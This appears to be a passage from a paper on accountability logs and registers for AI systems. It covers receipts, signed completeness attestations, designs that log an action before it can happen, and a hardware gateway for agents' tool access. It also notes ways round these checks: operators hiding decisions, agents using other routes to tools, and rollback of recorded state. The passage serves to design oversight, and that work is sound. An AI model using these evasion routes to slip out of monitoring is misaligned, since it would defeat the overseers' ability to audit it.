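Receipts let other people detect some omissions. A client with a receipt from Beshane's program can demand the matching record, much as the holder of an SCT can ask a certificate log for an inclusion proof. This works only when the client wants the record to exist. A customer who has secretly received a model without safeguards has no reason to complain, and an operator planning to hide a decision would not issue a receipt.

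Reilly addresses omissions with a completeness attestation, a statement that the register's operator signs at regular intervals. In it, the operator declares which systems the register is supposed to cover and how the operator searched for any that were missing. A company might declare that its register covers every AI system its staff use, and that it searched its purchase records and network traffic. The company can run the register itself, but it has to publish the latest hash at least once a day, and outside timestamp and archive services keep evidence of that hash. The declaration doesn't find hidden systems, but it gives investigators a specific claim to test. If they find an unlisted system, the company has signed a false or careless statement.

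AIREP's comparison program marks missing evidence as missing instead of assuming that all went well. It can check whether every intended recipient of an instruction is accounted for only if someone supplies a list of those recipients. For confidential exceptions, perhaps only the people who approved them would know the full list.

The strongest designs require an action to be logged before it can happen. In Ryan's scheme, the device can decrypt data only after the request is in the log. In the surveillance scheme, a provider could refuse a request that has no matching commitment on the public ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, as future work, that agents reach their tools only through a gateway whose hardware attests that it is running the published recording software. Outsiders could then check the gateway's software, but they would still need to know that agents had no other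 route to the tools.

Such hardware needs protection against its own operator, who can interrupt it and restore an earlier state, erasing everything it has recorded since, as Allen and colleagues describe. Fox-IT feared that the DigiNotar intruder had done much the same with a backup. Several machines can guard against this by tracking one another's latest state. A public blockchain can also do so, but Allen and colleagues report that many attempts to do this are flawed and that a correct version may be considerably slower.
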